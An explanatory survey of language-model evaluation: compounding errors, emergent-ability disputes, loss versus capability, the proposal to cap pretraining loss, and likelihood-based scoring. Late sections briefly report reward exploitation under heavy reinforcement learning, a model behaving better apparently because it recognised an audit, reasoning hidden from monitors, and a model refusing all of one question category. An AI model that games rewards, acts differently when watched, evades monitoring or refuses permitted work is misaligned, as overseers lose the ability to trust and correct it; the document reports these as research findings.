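With s at 50%, a step accuracy of 99% gives a horizon of 69 steps, 99.5% gives 138 and 99.75% gives 277. Each improvement in accuracy is half the size of the last, yet each doubles the horizon. LeCun's argument that errors compound uses the same arithmetic as the more hopeful argument that halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can manage.

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether step accuracy stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that mapped common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant 99%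 accuracy per step, reaching that failure rate would have taken 69 turns.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. With a correct record, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers put more wrong totals into the record. Models with over 200 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct record, but they also got worse after a record full of errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

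Self-conditioning lowers a model's accuracy on the steps after its first error, and so lowers the average over all steps. It cannot lower a score that requires every step to be right, because the first error has already made that score zero. An evaluator who uses the average as p in p^L will therefore underestimate how often the model completes the whole task without a mistake.

The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 "thinking" models, which were trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering. At turn 100, they were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. This is direct evidence against treating errors as unrecoverable in general. However, the models were not finding and fixing their mistakes, since Sinha and colleagues note that they did not look back at their earlier answers at all.

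The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If steps were independent, these figures would imply a step accuracy of about 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.81% for Gemini. A test of 1,000 separate steps would show about two errors for Gemini and probably none for GPT-5, a very small difference compared with the 18-fold gap on the long task.

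The task is artificial. Real work can often be done correctly in several ways, and mistakes can often be undone. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their test as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

### Emergent abilities

The p^L formula is also central to a dispute over whether models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then scores rose sharply. Dozens of other tasks followed a similar pattern. The dispute matters for safety because a dangerous ability might also appear without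 warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attribute the suddenness to the metric. They assume that loss falls smoothly as a power of model size. The chance of getting a token right is exp(−loss), and the chance of an exact match on L tokens is that probability raised to the power L, again assuming independence. They say this assumption is false but close enough to reproduce the published curves.

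They contrast exact match with token edit distance, which counts the same changes as word error rate, but in tokens and without dividing by length. Its expected value is about L × (1 − p), which changes in a straight line with p. In the following example the target has five tokens and the loss halves with each tenfold increase in size:

| Relative model size | Loss (nats per token) | Token accuracy | Average edit distance | Exact match |
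|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 14% | 4.3 | 0.005% |
| 10 | 1 | 37% | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 61% | 2.0 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 78% | 1.1 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.125 | 88% | 0.6 | 54% |

Edit distance improves from the start, while exact match barely moves over the first tenfold increase and then climbs quickly. A small test makes the climb look even more abrupt. With 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the next one would score zero about half the time.

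### Tests of the metric explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested this on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When answers had four or five digits, exact match jumped in the largest models, but token edit distance on the same outputs improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on exact match. Exact match also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. Four model sizes are few for judging whether a curve is smooth, but the comparison is unusually clean because only the metric changed.

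The researchers next analysed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, more than 92% of cases came from two metrics: exact match and multiple-choice grade, which gives credit only if the correct option gets the highest probability. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks use those two metrics. Comparing metrics on the same tasks gives stronger evidence. On tasks where the scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped under multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the truth.

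Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. The average error of networks that compress and rebuild small photographs fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, an "ability" to rebuild images suddenly appeared. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only if a model classified several in a row correctly.

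These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created every reported jump. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that partial credit does not remove

Wei and colleagues had considered the metric explanation a year earlier. They acknowledged that exact match can disguise gradual progress, and found on six BIG-Bench tasks that loss improved at model sizes where the usual scores had not yet changed. But on three tasks that require written answers, performance still jumped under metrics that give partial credit (BLEU, ROUGE and the learned metric BLEURT).

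A metric can give partial credit and still be nonlinear in per-token accuracy. If each token matches with probability p, a run of four matches with probability p^4, and BLEU's geometric mean over runs of one to four tokens comes to about p^2.5. Token accuracy of 30% then gives a BLEU score of 5, and 60% gives 28. Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that a version of ROUGE also changes sharply with small changes in the error rate. This weakens Wei and colleagues' evidence but does not invalidate it, because BLEU is much less nonlinear than exact match on a long answer.

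Their loss curves are harder to explain away. On the tasks with written answers, loss began to fall faster at about the model size where the scores jumped. On multiple-choice tasks, the probabilities of the right and wrong options at first rose together and separated only at about the size where accuracy rose, so the falling loss before that point did not mean the models were getting better at telling right options from wrong ones.

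Multiple-choice tests also pose a problem for the metric explanation, because they have no long answers in which errors could compound. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the multiple-choice grade metric is all or nothing. That explains why the score on one question flips suddenly, but the average over thousands of questions will jump only if many of them flip at about the same model size.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, ran 56 models on tasks with reported jumps, including MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions. They used a continuous score, the probability of the correct option divided by the total probability of all the listed options. With this score, performance rose smoothly on a set of Persian questions but still rose sharply on MMLU and an arithmetic test. When they used the raw probability of the correct option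 instead, the arithmetic jump disappeared but the MMLU jump remained. Whether an ability appears emergent can therefore depend on the choice of continuous score.

Wu and Lo attribute the flat average among small models to gains and losses that cancel out. As these models grew, they improved and then got worse on easy questions, and did the reverse on hard ones. Past a certain size, both groups improved and the average rose sharply. One hard question asks where heat "doesn't flow from". Small models gave the correct option the lowest probability, 18% on average, and gave 29% to the option that would be right without the "doesn't". By fitting the easy and hard groups separately, Wu and Lo predicted the coming rise on MMLU from the smaller models alone, which a standard curve fit failed to do. However, they sorted questions into easy and hard by the scores of the same small models whose trends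 they then plotted, so luck in those scores may account for part of the pattern.

### Token edit distance as a substitute for exact match

Wu and Lo also tested token edit distance on a BIG-Bench task that asks models to unscramble words. Exact match showed the familiar jump. Edit distance improved steadily among the smaller models and then went flat. It correlated little with exact match and was nearly the same for easy, medium and hard questions. This evidence comes from only one dataset, and their own replacement metric, based on similarity of meaning, also correlated poorly with exact match.

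If the right answer to an addition problem is 4,821 and each digit is a token, then 4,822 and 9,821 both have an edit distance of one, although the first is off by 1 and the second by 5,000. A model that learned to copy the likely first digit and guess the rest would improve its edit distance without getting closer to being able to add. A smooth curve under edit distance may therefore reflect something other than the ability to add.

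### Work since 2025

Later research has partly changed the question. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews a proposal by Du and colleagues to compare models by training loss instead of size. They define an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. They attribute the sharp improvement to models crossing a critical level of loss, not only to the metric. The review also covers Lu and colleagues, who trace supposedly emergent abilities to in-context learning (the use of examples in the prompt), memory and knowledge of language.

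*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some researchers call an ability emergent just because nobody trained the model for it. The choice of metric doesn't affect that claim, because an ability nobody trained for can still improve gradually.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looked for jumps without using a pass-or-fail score and found abrupt changes at the same point in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. It argues that an artifact of one metric could not cause them all. But these measures describe the text that small models write, so the result does not show that large models suddenly learn to add. In October 2026 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

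### Choosing between the scores

Exact-match and edit-distance scores can be calculated from how often a model errs and how its errors cluster, so a sharp rise in exact match is not by itself evidence of a sudden change inside the model. But calculation alone cannot determine which metric to use, because that depends on the consequences of a mistake. A bank account number with one wrong digit is useless, so for that purpose the model becomes useful only when exact match jumps, even if its token accuracy was rising smoothly beforehand.

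Per-token and whole-answer scoring can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose two models each write 100 answers of 100 tokens. Model A makes 100 errors, all in five answers, and model B makes 50 errors, scattered at random. B has higher token accuracy (99.5% versus 99%), but A gets 95 answers completely right and B only about 61. An editor who corrects every answer by hand would have half as many tokens to fix with B, but a company that sends answers out unread would be better off with A.

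## Token-level loss compared with measured capability across models

Loss is easy to measure because it takes one pass over a fixed text and nobody has to grade answers. To find out whether models with lower loss also perform tasks better, researchers compare the loss of many models with their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). These studies are observational, so other differences between the models could explain any correlation.

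The most important difference is that developers usually report loss for the base model but benchmark scores for the finished assistant. They first train the base model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They then turn it into an assistant, increasingly by reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests.

### Loss and benchmark scores among base models

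In 2022 Mengzhou Xia and colleagues studied OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They compared perplexity with accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, using copies of each model saved at different points in its training. Perplexity predicted accuracy well, whatever the size of the model. A large model early in training did about as well as a small model late in training if the two had the same perplexity.

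The OPT models are well suited to comparisons of per-token loss because they share a tokenizer and training data. Even among these models, a falling loss did not always mean greater factual accuracy. Early in training, models of every size assigned increasing probability to grammatical passages with made-up content. The larger models later learned that such passages were unlikely, but the small ones did not.

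In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang and colleagues extended the comparison to about 30 public models from different organizations. They measured loss in bits per character, to allow for different tokenizers, on web text, Python code and mathematical papers, each matched to a group of benchmarks. Within each group, the average benchmark score fell almost in a straight line as loss rose, with a correlation of about −0.95. The title refers to compression because a model that predicts a text better can encode it in fewer bits.

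The models ranged from weak to strong, which strengthens any correlation, as happened with the word-overlap metrics. They were also base models, so the result does not cover models that have had heavy reinforcement learning.

### Forecasts from the likelihood of reference solutions

Besides measuring a model's loss on general text, researchers can measure the probability it gives to a correct solution to a benchmark task. This helps most with small models, which often solve none of the hard tasks. Suppose a reference program has 50 tokens and two small models have losses of 0.4 and 0.3 nats per token on it. Their chances of writing exactly that program are about 1 in 500 million and 1 in 3 million. These likelihoods clearly separate the two models, even though both would probably score zero on a test that runs their programs.

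In *DataDecide* (2025), Ian Magnusson and colleagues used likelihood scores to choose among 25 text collections for training. They trained small models on each collection and checked whether the collection that scored better at small scale also gave the better model at 1 billion parameters. On several benchmarks, including two programming tests, they chose correctly more than 80% of the time, using 0.01% of the larger model's compute.

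In *Signal and Noise*, David Heineman and colleagues defined a benchmark's signal as how widely it separates good models from bad ones, and its noise as how much a model's score varies from one training step to the next. Across 30 benchmarks and 375 models, decisions based on small experiments tended to be more reliable when the benchmark had a higher signal-to-noise ratio. Replacing accuracy with a likelihood score often improved that ratio.

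Forecasters usually predict a model's success on a task in two steps. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues first predicted the loss on a task from a model's size and amount of training data, then predicted accuracy from that loss. Using small models trained with 1% as much compute as the target models, they predicted the accuracy of a 7-billion- and a 13-billion-parameter model to within two points on four multiple-choice tasks. Tasks whose scores fluctuated more during training were harder to forecast.

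Written solutions are a harder test. In 2025 Rylan Schaeffer and three colleagues compared three forecasts of pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. One forecast used compute, another used model size and training data, and the third used the likelihood of reference solutions. The likelihood formula's fitted constants were the most stable, holding across about five orders of magnitude of compute, compared with roughly two for the others. But it predicted the largest model's success no better than the other formulas did, and slightly worse when k was large.

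A model that uses a different method, or writes two pages of working first, may assign a low probability to the reference text and still get the answer right. The forecasts above are therefore most reliable for base models within one family, which is also where developers most need them.

### OpenAI's case for loss as a common yardstick

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring the strongest models by their loss. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor (or equivalently a compressor) on a very large body of data. If that is right, progress in prediction is the best guide to progress in AI, and a test of any one skill measures only part of that progress.

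According to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the proposal also has four practical advantages: loss sums up broad abilities in one number, does not saturate as easily as ordinary benchmarks, may provide warning of abilities that nobody has yet tested for, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone.

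OpenAI published the losses of its base models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model 0.732. Perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1 across these models.

Pachocki associates, in hindsight, a loss of about 0.76 with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, stresses that the chart measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, though he finds it fascinating how well the two still correlate.

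METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.732 to 0.70 would take nearly a year and a half at the earlier rate and about 11 weeks at the later rate.

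### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which he argues makes it a poor basis for a limit.

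As evidence, he compares loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index, created by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss differently, so the loss figures below are comparable only within each company.

| Model | Company | Base-model loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
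| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models, o1 and o3, to work through a problem in writing before answering. They scored 15 and 22 points above GPT-4o at practically the same loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped the weaker model first. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

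Anthropic's choice of index does not explain the gap. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1 on the public version. It also finds that the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models.

The table's apparent support for Pachocki depends on one model. Across the five OpenAI models, the correlation between loss and index is −0.88, but without GPT-6.2 Astra it is +0.08, or practically zero. The broken translation system was a similar outlier that made BLEU look better. In the OpenAI data, a very large fall in loss went with a very large gain in ability, but loss doesn't explain the order of the other four models.

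The Claude models of 2026 fit Pachocki's view better. 机器之心 reports both loss and an ability index for seven of them, including three that Anthropic has not released, and the correlation between the two is −0.95. But loss and ability both improved over those months, so anything else that improved steadily would also correlate with ability. In one small exception to the trend, an internal model from August had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 versus 0.243) but also a lower index (175.8 versus 177.4).

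Token-level loss tracked measured capability worst in 2024 and 2025, when developers were adding large-scale reinforcement learning to base models that had hardly changed. It tracked capability much better in 2026, when the base models were improving quickly.

### Progress at a fixed loss

A few striking pairs cannot reveal how much of the usual rate of progress comes from outside pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He took 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula that amounts to this:

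index = constant − a × base-model loss + b × release date

He adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the index (R² = 0.90), and b is estimated at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. So if two models have equally good base models but were released a year apart, the later one should score about 7 points higher.

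The best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year over roughly the same period. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov reasons that if the same holds for the leading laboratories, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. He adds that a cap may still be worthwhile.

The R² of 0.90 is for loss and release date together, so it does not show that loss alone explains 90% of the variance in ability. Release date is a proxy for everything other than base-model loss that improved over time, such as better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and training data suited to the benchmarks. All 19 models were reasoning models, so the sample excludes the largest known gain at a fixed loss, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 in less than a year.

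If pre-training loss were actually capped, developers would shift their effort to whatever still improved their models, and the gain at a fixed loss could exceed 6.9 points a year. The gain could also stop if further post-training needs better base models. Ivanov says he is unsure whether his result would hold under a cap. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

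### The acceleration that capability indexes do not show

The Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR found no break in the Epoch index or in an index of its own at the time of a sevenfold acceleration in loss. If capability depended on loss alone, it should have accelerated too.

Part of the answer may be that OpenAI's loss had been unusually flat beforehand. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the research accumulated over that time all at once. The break coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's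 president described in similar terms. Anthropic's figures fit this account, since its loss kept falling before 2026 and the decline then accelerated less clearly than OpenAI's.

A backlog of research explains why loss fell so fast, but not why the indexes didn't improve to match. In a December 5 note that had less review than METR's full reports, three METR researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as a long chain of reasoning before an answer. Benchmarks let a model write those tokens and give it credit for the result. Loss excludes them because it is measured by predicting a fixed text, and Pachocki's essay itself notes that such reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

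Suppose better use of output tokens contributed 12 of the 14 index points gained in 2025, and better prediction contributed the other 2. If the shares were reversed in 2026, the index would still rise 14 points a year, while loss would suddenly fall much faster. The two changes would have to offset each other closely, which is a reason for caution. But the 2026 trend covers only nine months, and index scores are noisy enough to hide an imperfect match.

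There is also no reason to expect equal falls in loss to bring equal gains in the index. A fall from 0.90 to 0.85 might raise the index more than a fall from 0.80 to 0.75. Neither scale has a natural unit, so a curved trend in one is consistent with a straight trend in the other, but the two together rule out a constant ratio between changes in loss and changes in ability.

### Tokenizers, test sets and company scales

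The shape of OpenAI's curve might also partly reflect how OpenAI measured loss. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would then be about 0.96 in the new units, and the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would be 0.05 instead of less than 0.01. Part of the flat stretch before 2026 would be an artifact of the tokenizer change, and METR's sevenfold acceleration would shrink. METR's estimate already ranges from fourfold to tenfold, depending on how METR fits the trend.

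OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out data set is small. This is less of a problem for comparing its own models, because every model predicts the same text and an unusually hard file raises all their losses together. The kind of text is a bigger worry. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test made only of code could exaggerate their general improvement. Ivanov measured loss on web text, on code and on a miscellaneous mix, all newer than the models' training data, and the choice of text barely affected his main estimate. That is some reassurance, but single data sets agreed with one another less well than the mixes did, and OpenAI used a single source.

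Raw losses can't be compared between companies, because each company used its own data and its own units. Anthropic's best internal model has a loss of 0.225, and OpenAI's has a loss of 0.732. Proportional changes avoid the problem of units. From mid-2024 to November 2026, loss fell by 19% at both OpenAI (from GPT-4o to the unreleased model) and Anthropic (from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its latest internal model). However, a 19% fall may be harder to achieve on one data set than on another.

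Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have because no one can fully predict what a programmer will type next. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.6, the step from 0.761 to 0.732 removed 18% of the removable loss. If the floor is 0.3, it removed 6%. Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses of his proposal, along with the difficulty of comparing laboratories. Larsen and colleagues think the second problem is easy to solve, because a third party could build one data set and test every company's models on it.

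### What happens when loss becomes a limit

A developer normally wants loss to be as low as possible, but a cap gives it a reason to make loss look high. Larsen and colleagues illustrate this with a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but it assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, and the logarithm of zero makes its perplexity infinite.

Auditors would catch that trick at once, but a milder version would be harder to spot. If one token in 1,000 contains a Z, and a model gives those tokens a probability of one in a million instead of one half, its average loss rises by 0.013. That is nearly half the gap in loss between GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased model that follows it, yet hardly any user would notice the change.

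Companies may raise measured loss without acting in bad faith. Kaplan mentions changes to the end of the training schedule, extra training objectives and text formats that differ from those in the test, all of which can raise it without weakening the finished model. Customers do not pay for low loss, so a company gives up almost nothing by raising it. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. Larsen and colleagues would want auditors to read the training code and data, and they concede that it may be unclear what counts as gaming. They still support a cap as part of a wider set of limits.

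Kaplan also objects that if pretraining were capped, laboratories would probably apply more intense reinforcement learning to smaller base models, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and if the reward in one of them is badly designed, heavy optimization teaches the model to exploit that reward.

Kaplan supports this with automated audits of four Claude models that went through post-training together. Their scores for misaligned behavior, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, 3.10 and 2.79 for the two in between, and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which has the strongest base model. He calls the evidence preliminary, and it is thin because it covers only four models. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognized the audit. The audits also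 did not vary the amount of reinforcement learning, which is what the objection is about.

A stronger base model can also be harder to monitor because it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI found that as loss fell, its models could complete a wider range of tasks without written reasoning. Kaplan accepts this but thinks better base models would also make better monitors. He would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

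### Averages over long texts

Average loss can also hide whether a model can use the whole of a long document, because most tokens depend on the few sentences before them. The tokens that show this ability are the handful that depend on something many pages back, such as the name of a character or the value of a variable.

Suppose a document has 10,000 tokens, of which 100 depend on distant text. Model A gives each of these tokens a probability of 50%, and model B gives each 1%. On the remaining tokens, A has an average loss of 2.00 nats per token and B a slightly better 1.95.

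| | Loss on 9,900 ordinary tokens | Loss on 100 distant-context tokens | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.00 | 0.69 | 1.99 | 7.3 |
| Model B | 1.95 | 4.61 | 1.98 | 7.2 |

Model B has the lower perplexity although it barely uses the distant text. This result depends on how rare the important tokens are. If they made up 9% of the document, the share that Arbuzov and colleagues cite for natural text, Model A would have the lower perplexity, at 1.88 against 2.19.

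In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (2024), Lizhe Fang and colleagues proposed a remedy called LongPPL, which measures perplexity only on key tokens. To find these, they compute each token's probability twice, once with the whole preceding text and once with only a short stretch of it. Key tokens are those that become much more likely with the long context and that the model then predicts well. LongPPL correlated with scores on long-document benchmarks as strongly as −0.96, while ordinary perplexity predicted those scores poorly.

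Tianyu Gao and colleagues found that using perplexity to choose a training mixture can lead a developer to pick the wrong one. They trained models on mixtures with different shares of long documents. Perplexity on long books kept improving as that share rose, but a mixture made up entirely of long documents did clearly worse on long-document tasks. They therefore based their decisions on a broad set of tasks instead.

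Researchers then applied the same idea to training. When fine-tuning models, Fang and colleagues gave more weight to tokens that benefit from distant context, and benchmark scores improved. In 2025 Falko Helm and colleagues compared several such weighting schemes and found that unequal weights helped with long documents. The model that picks out the important tokens can be much smaller than the one being trained, which keeps the compute for the extra pass over the text manageable.

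## Token probabilities compared with the answers a model writes

Two models that differ in both loss and ability usually differ in training too, so it is hard to tell what the choice of score contributed. Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring one model twice on the same questions, once by the probabilities it gives to possible answers and once by the answer it writes. Any difference between the two scores must then come from how the evaluator asks for and reads the answer.

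### Multiple-choice scoring by likelihood

A multiple-choice test lets an evaluator score a model that writes nothing at all. For each question, the evaluator:

1. appends the first option to the question, as if the model had given that answer;
2. runs the model over the text with teacher forcing and records the log-probability of each token in the option;
3. adds these values up, or averages them;
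4. repeats this for the other options and takes the one with the highest result as the model's choice.

Adding token log probabilities favors short options. Averaging them partly corrects for this, so the two methods can lead to different choices. Suppose one option has two tokens with a probability of 0.3 each, and another has four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. The first option has the higher total probability (0.09 versus 0.06), but the second has the higher average per token.

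A variant that uses less compute is common for MMLU exam questions. The prompt lists the options, labeled A to D, and the evaluator compares only the probabilities of those four letters as the first token of the reply.

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of higher-level mathematics, uses likelihood scoring because this method gives the same result every time and needs no program to find the answer in a written reply. Such programs can cause large errors. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the same set of written replies scored from 54.59% to 90.37% under three rules for extracting the answer.

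### Surface form competition

Likelihood scoring can also undervalue a correct option when another wording of the same answer is more probable. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the question "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a capable model answering in its own words would probably write "bathtub". All possible wordings share a total probability of 1, so any probability assigned to "bathtub" is unavailable to "whirlpool bath".

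Suppose a question's answer options include "whirlpool bath", which is correct, and "puddle". The model gives "whirlpool bath" 1%, "puddle" 2%, and "bathtub" and "a bathtub", which aren't options, a combined 60%. An evaluator that compares only the options records "puddle" as the model's choice, even though answers with the right meaning received 61% of the probability.

Holtzman and colleagues' remedy is to divide each option's probability by the probability it has after a neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:" with no question before it:

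corrected score = p(option | question) ÷ p(option | neutral prompt)

| Option | After the question | After the neutral prompt | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whirlpool bath | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Puddle | 2% | 0.1% | 20 |
| Cup | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1 |
| Coffee cup | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |

The question makes "whirlpool bath" 100 times as likely and "puddle" only 20 times as likely, so the right option now wins.

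With the largest GPT-3 model, this correction gave the best or joint best accuracy on 62.5% of the data sets. But no formula won everywhere:

| Test | Total probability | Average per token | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (endings for short passages) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

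The wrong endings in HellaSwag are on topic but oddly written, so how fluent an ending is on its own helps identify the right one. Correcting for fluency removes that evidence. On the same science questions, one model scores 33% or 58% depending only on the calculation applied to its predictions.

To test their explanation, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a set of questions about causes and effects. They measured how likely "the bar closed" is after each of two causes, "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM", rather than how likely each cause is after "The bar closed because". The scored words are then the same for both causes, so different wordings can't compete for probability. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original form but left it at about −12 in the reversed form.

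All three formulas had to score the same on the reversed questions, because they differ only in how they adjust for the scored words. The researchers nonetheless take the tie as evidence that competition was the main problem. The change in uncorrected accuracy after the reversal is more informative. Accuracy rose in four of the eight models, stayed the same in one and fell in three, including the largest (from 85.2% to 83.6%). The correction clearly helps on many tests, but this experiment gives only weak support for the researchers' explanation.

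*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which competition cannot change the model's choice. If the total probability of all unlisted wordings is smaller than the gap between the top two options, giving all of it to the runner-up would not change which option wins. In the bath example, unlisted wordings hold about 96% and the gap is one point, so competition could easily change the choice. If a prompt that lists the options raises "whirlpool bath" to 70% and "puddle" to 15%, unlisted wordings hold at most 15%, which is less than the 55-point gap, so competition cannot change the choice.

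### The first token and the written answer

Comparing letters largely avoids the problem of wording, but it assumes that the model would start its reply with a letter. Chat assistants often start with "Sure", or refuse to answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the likeliest letter differs from the option chosen in the written reply. They tested six chat models, presented each question ten times with the options in different orders, and used trained classifiers to read the replies. These are the results for four of the models on MMLU:

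| Model | Letter and reply disagree | Accuracy of replies | Accuracy of letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

Mixtral's accuracy is almost the same under both methods, although they chose different options on 9% of questions. This is because the number of questions that only the first method got right is about the same as the number that only the second got right. Similar accuracy is therefore poor evidence that two methods measure the same thing.

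On survey questions about public issues, disagreement between Llama 2 7B's most probable answer letter and its written answer reached 66.2%, partly because the model often declined to give an opinion. It also refused every MMLU question in the "moral scenarios" category, though its letter probabilities still gave a choice. Someone studying what the model has learned might prefer letter probabilities, but they are a poor guide to the answers users will see.

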